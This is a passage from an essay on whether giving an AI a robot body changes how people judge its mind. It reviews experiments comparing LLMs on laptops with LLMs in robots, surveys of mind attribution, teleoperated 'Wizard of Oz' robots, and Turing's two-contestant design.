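With the robot, judges took GPT-4o-mini for a person much less often than they took GPT-4 for one in text. But they also failed to recognise most of the real people behind the robot, a much higher rate of false negatives than in text. The lower rate of false positives alone therefore doesn't show that a robot protects judges from being misled. In the mirror game, by contrast, judges rejected most of the machines and still recognised most of the people.

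The experiments used different machines, people and tasks, so we can't attribute their different results to the body alone. They do suggest that movement helps a judge when the candidate produces it, but not when the person and the program share the same movement software.

### The same model in a laptop and a robot

People who know that something is a machine won't mistake it for a person, but they may still credit it with more of a mind than it has. To find out how much a body adds to that risk, researchers need to put the same program into different bodies and ask people how much of a mind it seems to have. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that there is little research on what makes AI seem conscious, and many experiments measure something related, such as whether a machine feels like a social presence.

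In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?* (May 2026), Biswas and Murray ran the same version of the language model Llama 3.2 on a laptop and in Pepper, a humanoid robot designed for conversation. The 32 participants talked with both, and all preferred Pepper. They also rated it higher as a social entity (p = .002) and felt more connection with it (p < .001). If Biswas and Murray used an ordinary paired test, the social-entity result corresponds to a moderate effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation in the differences between each person's two ratings.

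The participants also rated Pepper's answers as more relevant and easier to understand, although the same model wrote both machines' answers. The conversations weren't identical, so some of Pepper's answers may have been better. But if participants rated the answers higher because they liked the robot, its body encouraged the kind of overinterpretation that Harnad hoped a body would prevent. Participants could also easily guess the experiment's purpose, since everyone tried both machines.

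Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* by giving each of 60 participants only one machine. GPT-4o spoke through either a Pepper robot or a laptop, in a sympathetic or neutral tone, about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman who needed help with a fundraiser. Participants then rated the machine and said how many hours they would volunteer.

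The body made almost no difference to how much help people offered. They offered an average of 3.7 hours after talking with Pepper and 3.8 after talking with the laptop, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Perceived empathy scores were roughly 25.5 for Pepper and 24.5 for the laptop, a difference well within what chance could produce. The four groups didn't differ significantly in social presence either (p = .922).

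This doesn't refute Biswas and Murray's result. With 30 people per body, an experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The statistics Darwesh and colleagues published also correspond to a sample of 30 people, not 60, so it's unclear how many answers they analyzed.

Other comparisons have been just as mixed. In *Are robots social beings?*, a pilot study, people reported more social presence with a physical robot than with a virtual one matched for size, distance and responses. Ackermann, Henke and colleagues gave some of 56 students a tutor with a physical robot as well as an on-screen character, and found no significant link between the robot's presence and how humanlike the tutor seemed. The physical robot may matter less when students already have a talking character in front of them.

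Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, used sound to suggest that a voice assistant had a body. They gave its voice a location in the room and added everyday sound effects. People felt more strongly that it was there with them, but thought it was paying them less attention.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger impression of a person than text did, even when they knew the speech was artificial. In *Talking body*, an agent's body and voice both affected how humanlike it seemed, and an older synthetic voice scored lower than a modern AI voice or a human one.

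But voice does not always engage people more than text. In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who typed to a chatbot told it more about themselves and had more emotional conversations than people who spoke to one. The researchers suggest that text leaves users free to imagine the chatbot with whatever personality suits them. This would fit the ELIZA effect well, though people can confide in a chatbot without believing that it understands them.

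### Puppies, vacuum cleaners and chatbots

The kind of body matters more than having one. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 people in the United States rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them, then rated how much each could feel pain and pleasure, and how much it could plan and control itself, on scales from 0 to 100.

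Among the AI systems, the highest and lowest scores for feeling both went to systems with bodies. A robot puppy called Jennie scored 16.9, and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner scored 4.9. Jennie's lead over ChatGPT was of medium size, between 0.5 and 0.8 of a standard deviation, and people rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling as a rock. Even Jennie scored far below an ant. But for planning and self-control, Jennie came last of the AI systems with 21.9, while Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and has no body, came first with 39.4.

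A lifelike body can therefore make people more willing to attribute feelings to a machine without making them think it is intelligent. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports a survey of 529 people, who rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than robots, animals and infants, but lower for experience than everything except robots. This doesn't contradict the result for Jennie, because people asked about robots in general probably think of a metal humanoid before a robotic puppy.

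Pictures and descriptions leave out conversation, which may matter most. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's capacities for planning and feeling higher after seeing just three prompts and its replies. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a research review, suggests that conversation may be enough for children to treat a chatbot as someone, whatever it looks like. If so, giving it a machine's face may do little to stop them.

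*The Embodied Hijack* reports a similar pattern in research on artificial agents in general. People attribute beliefs and goals to systems they say have none, most reliably when a system produces language and responds to what they do. Harnad's robot would do both and also have a body. Judges would probably attribute at least as much to it as to a chatbot, unless it made mistakes that would not show in a chatbot's text.

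A body can expose a robot's mistakes, and charm doesn't necessarily excuse them. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 50 people made decisions with the robot Pepper, which sometimes interrupted them or pressed illogical suggestions on them. These errors reduced people's trust whether the robot gestured and made eye contact or stayed motionless. But people can distrust a robot's advice and still think it has a mind, just as they can with an annoying colleague.

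How much mind people attribute to a machine also depends heavily on the question asked. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) cites a survey in which 67 per cent of respondents thought ChatGPT might be conscious. Ladak and colleagues cite another in which 10 per cent believed it was sentient. Such large differences make it risky to compare a robot in one survey with a chatbot in another.

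### Whose performance is it?

Judges can also be wrong about where a robot's intelligence comes from. Researchers often use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which, as *Does the Personality of Consumers Influence the Assessment of the Experience* explains, a robot appears to act on its own while a person controls it from a distance. The operator sees the room through the robot's camera and decides what to do, and the robot's motors carry it out. A judge who credits the robot with a witty reply to a joke is therefore crediting it with the operator's wit.

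In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg News reported that the robots could walk using their own software but that employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. In a video from the event, a guest asked one of the robots about this, and it replied that a human was assisting it.

A guest who felt that somebody was behind the robot's conversation could have been right, but would have been mistaken to credit the robot with that person's mind. Unlike the man in Searle's robot, a teleoperator sees the cup, hears the request and understands both.

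A robot's performance is harder to judge when a person controls only part of it. A robot might balance by itself, let a person choose its words and use a program to close its fingers round a glass. To find out what the machine can do, a judge has to know which of these tasks the person did, and she can't learn that by watching it pour a drink. Engineers could cut the robot's connection to the outside world, but they would then be inspecting the machine rather than testing its behaviour.

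A company could pay people to write a chatbot's replies, just as it could pay them to control a robot secretly. The deception may be more persuasive with a robot, because people can see the machine itself do something, such as pour a drink.

### Turing's second contestant

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in *Anthropomorphism and AI* (2011) that Turing's test already solves the problem of people who are too ready to see minds in machines, which Proudfoot called "the forensic problem of anthropomorphism". If AI researchers themselves slip into make-believe about their machines, nobody can trust their reports that a machine is intelligent.

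Her solution depends on the interrogator having to choose between a machine and a person. An interrogator who tends to see a mind in anything that answers politely will see one in both contestants, so this tendency won't help the machine. The interrogator also has a reason to resist being charmed, because picking the machine means losing the game. The human contestant serves much the same purpose as the control group in a drug trial, which shows how many patients would have felt better without the drug.

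Participants in the Barcelona experiment met one operator at a time, so they could answer "AI" about nearly everyone. With a second contestant, they would have met the model and the hidden person together and had to say which was which, so they could not have leaned towards either answer.

But Turing's arrangement doesn't correct for a judge who misreads particular clues. A general readiness to see minds can't explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real people, because it would have helped both contestants equally. The model's casual persona probably persuaded them. Proudfoot could reply that the model had imitated a person very well, which is what Turing's test requires. That reply will be less satisfying to someone who wants to know whether the model understood the conversation.

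The three-player game also does not prevent the mistake that worried Weizenbaum. After the interrogator learns which contestant was the machine, she may still feel that it understood her.

The argument for adding a body is that the judge can then check results as well as form impressions. For example, whether the robot brought the right cup doesn't depend on how much she likes the robot. But a visible body usually ruins Turing's comparison, because the judge can see at once which contestant is the robot. Experimenters have to disguise the difference, as in the Motion Turing Test, which showed both people and robots as featureless figures.

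Testers could also have a person and a program each control a robot of the same model, while a judge tries to tell which is which. The judge could then still compare two contestants and ask for physical tasks, such as handing over a cup. But it is hard to give the person enough control. If the robot's own software does all the reaching and grasping, the judge learns nothing about either contestant from its movements, but the person may seem less capable than people are if they have to move the robot's fingers with a clumsy remote control.

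Harnad's full test would be harder to protect in this way. Someone who lived with the robot, which need not look human, would know it was a robot and would have no hidden human contestant to compare it with. After some years she would probably be sure that it had a mind. She would have watched it cope with far more than ELIZA ever did, but she would also have had years to grow fond of it.
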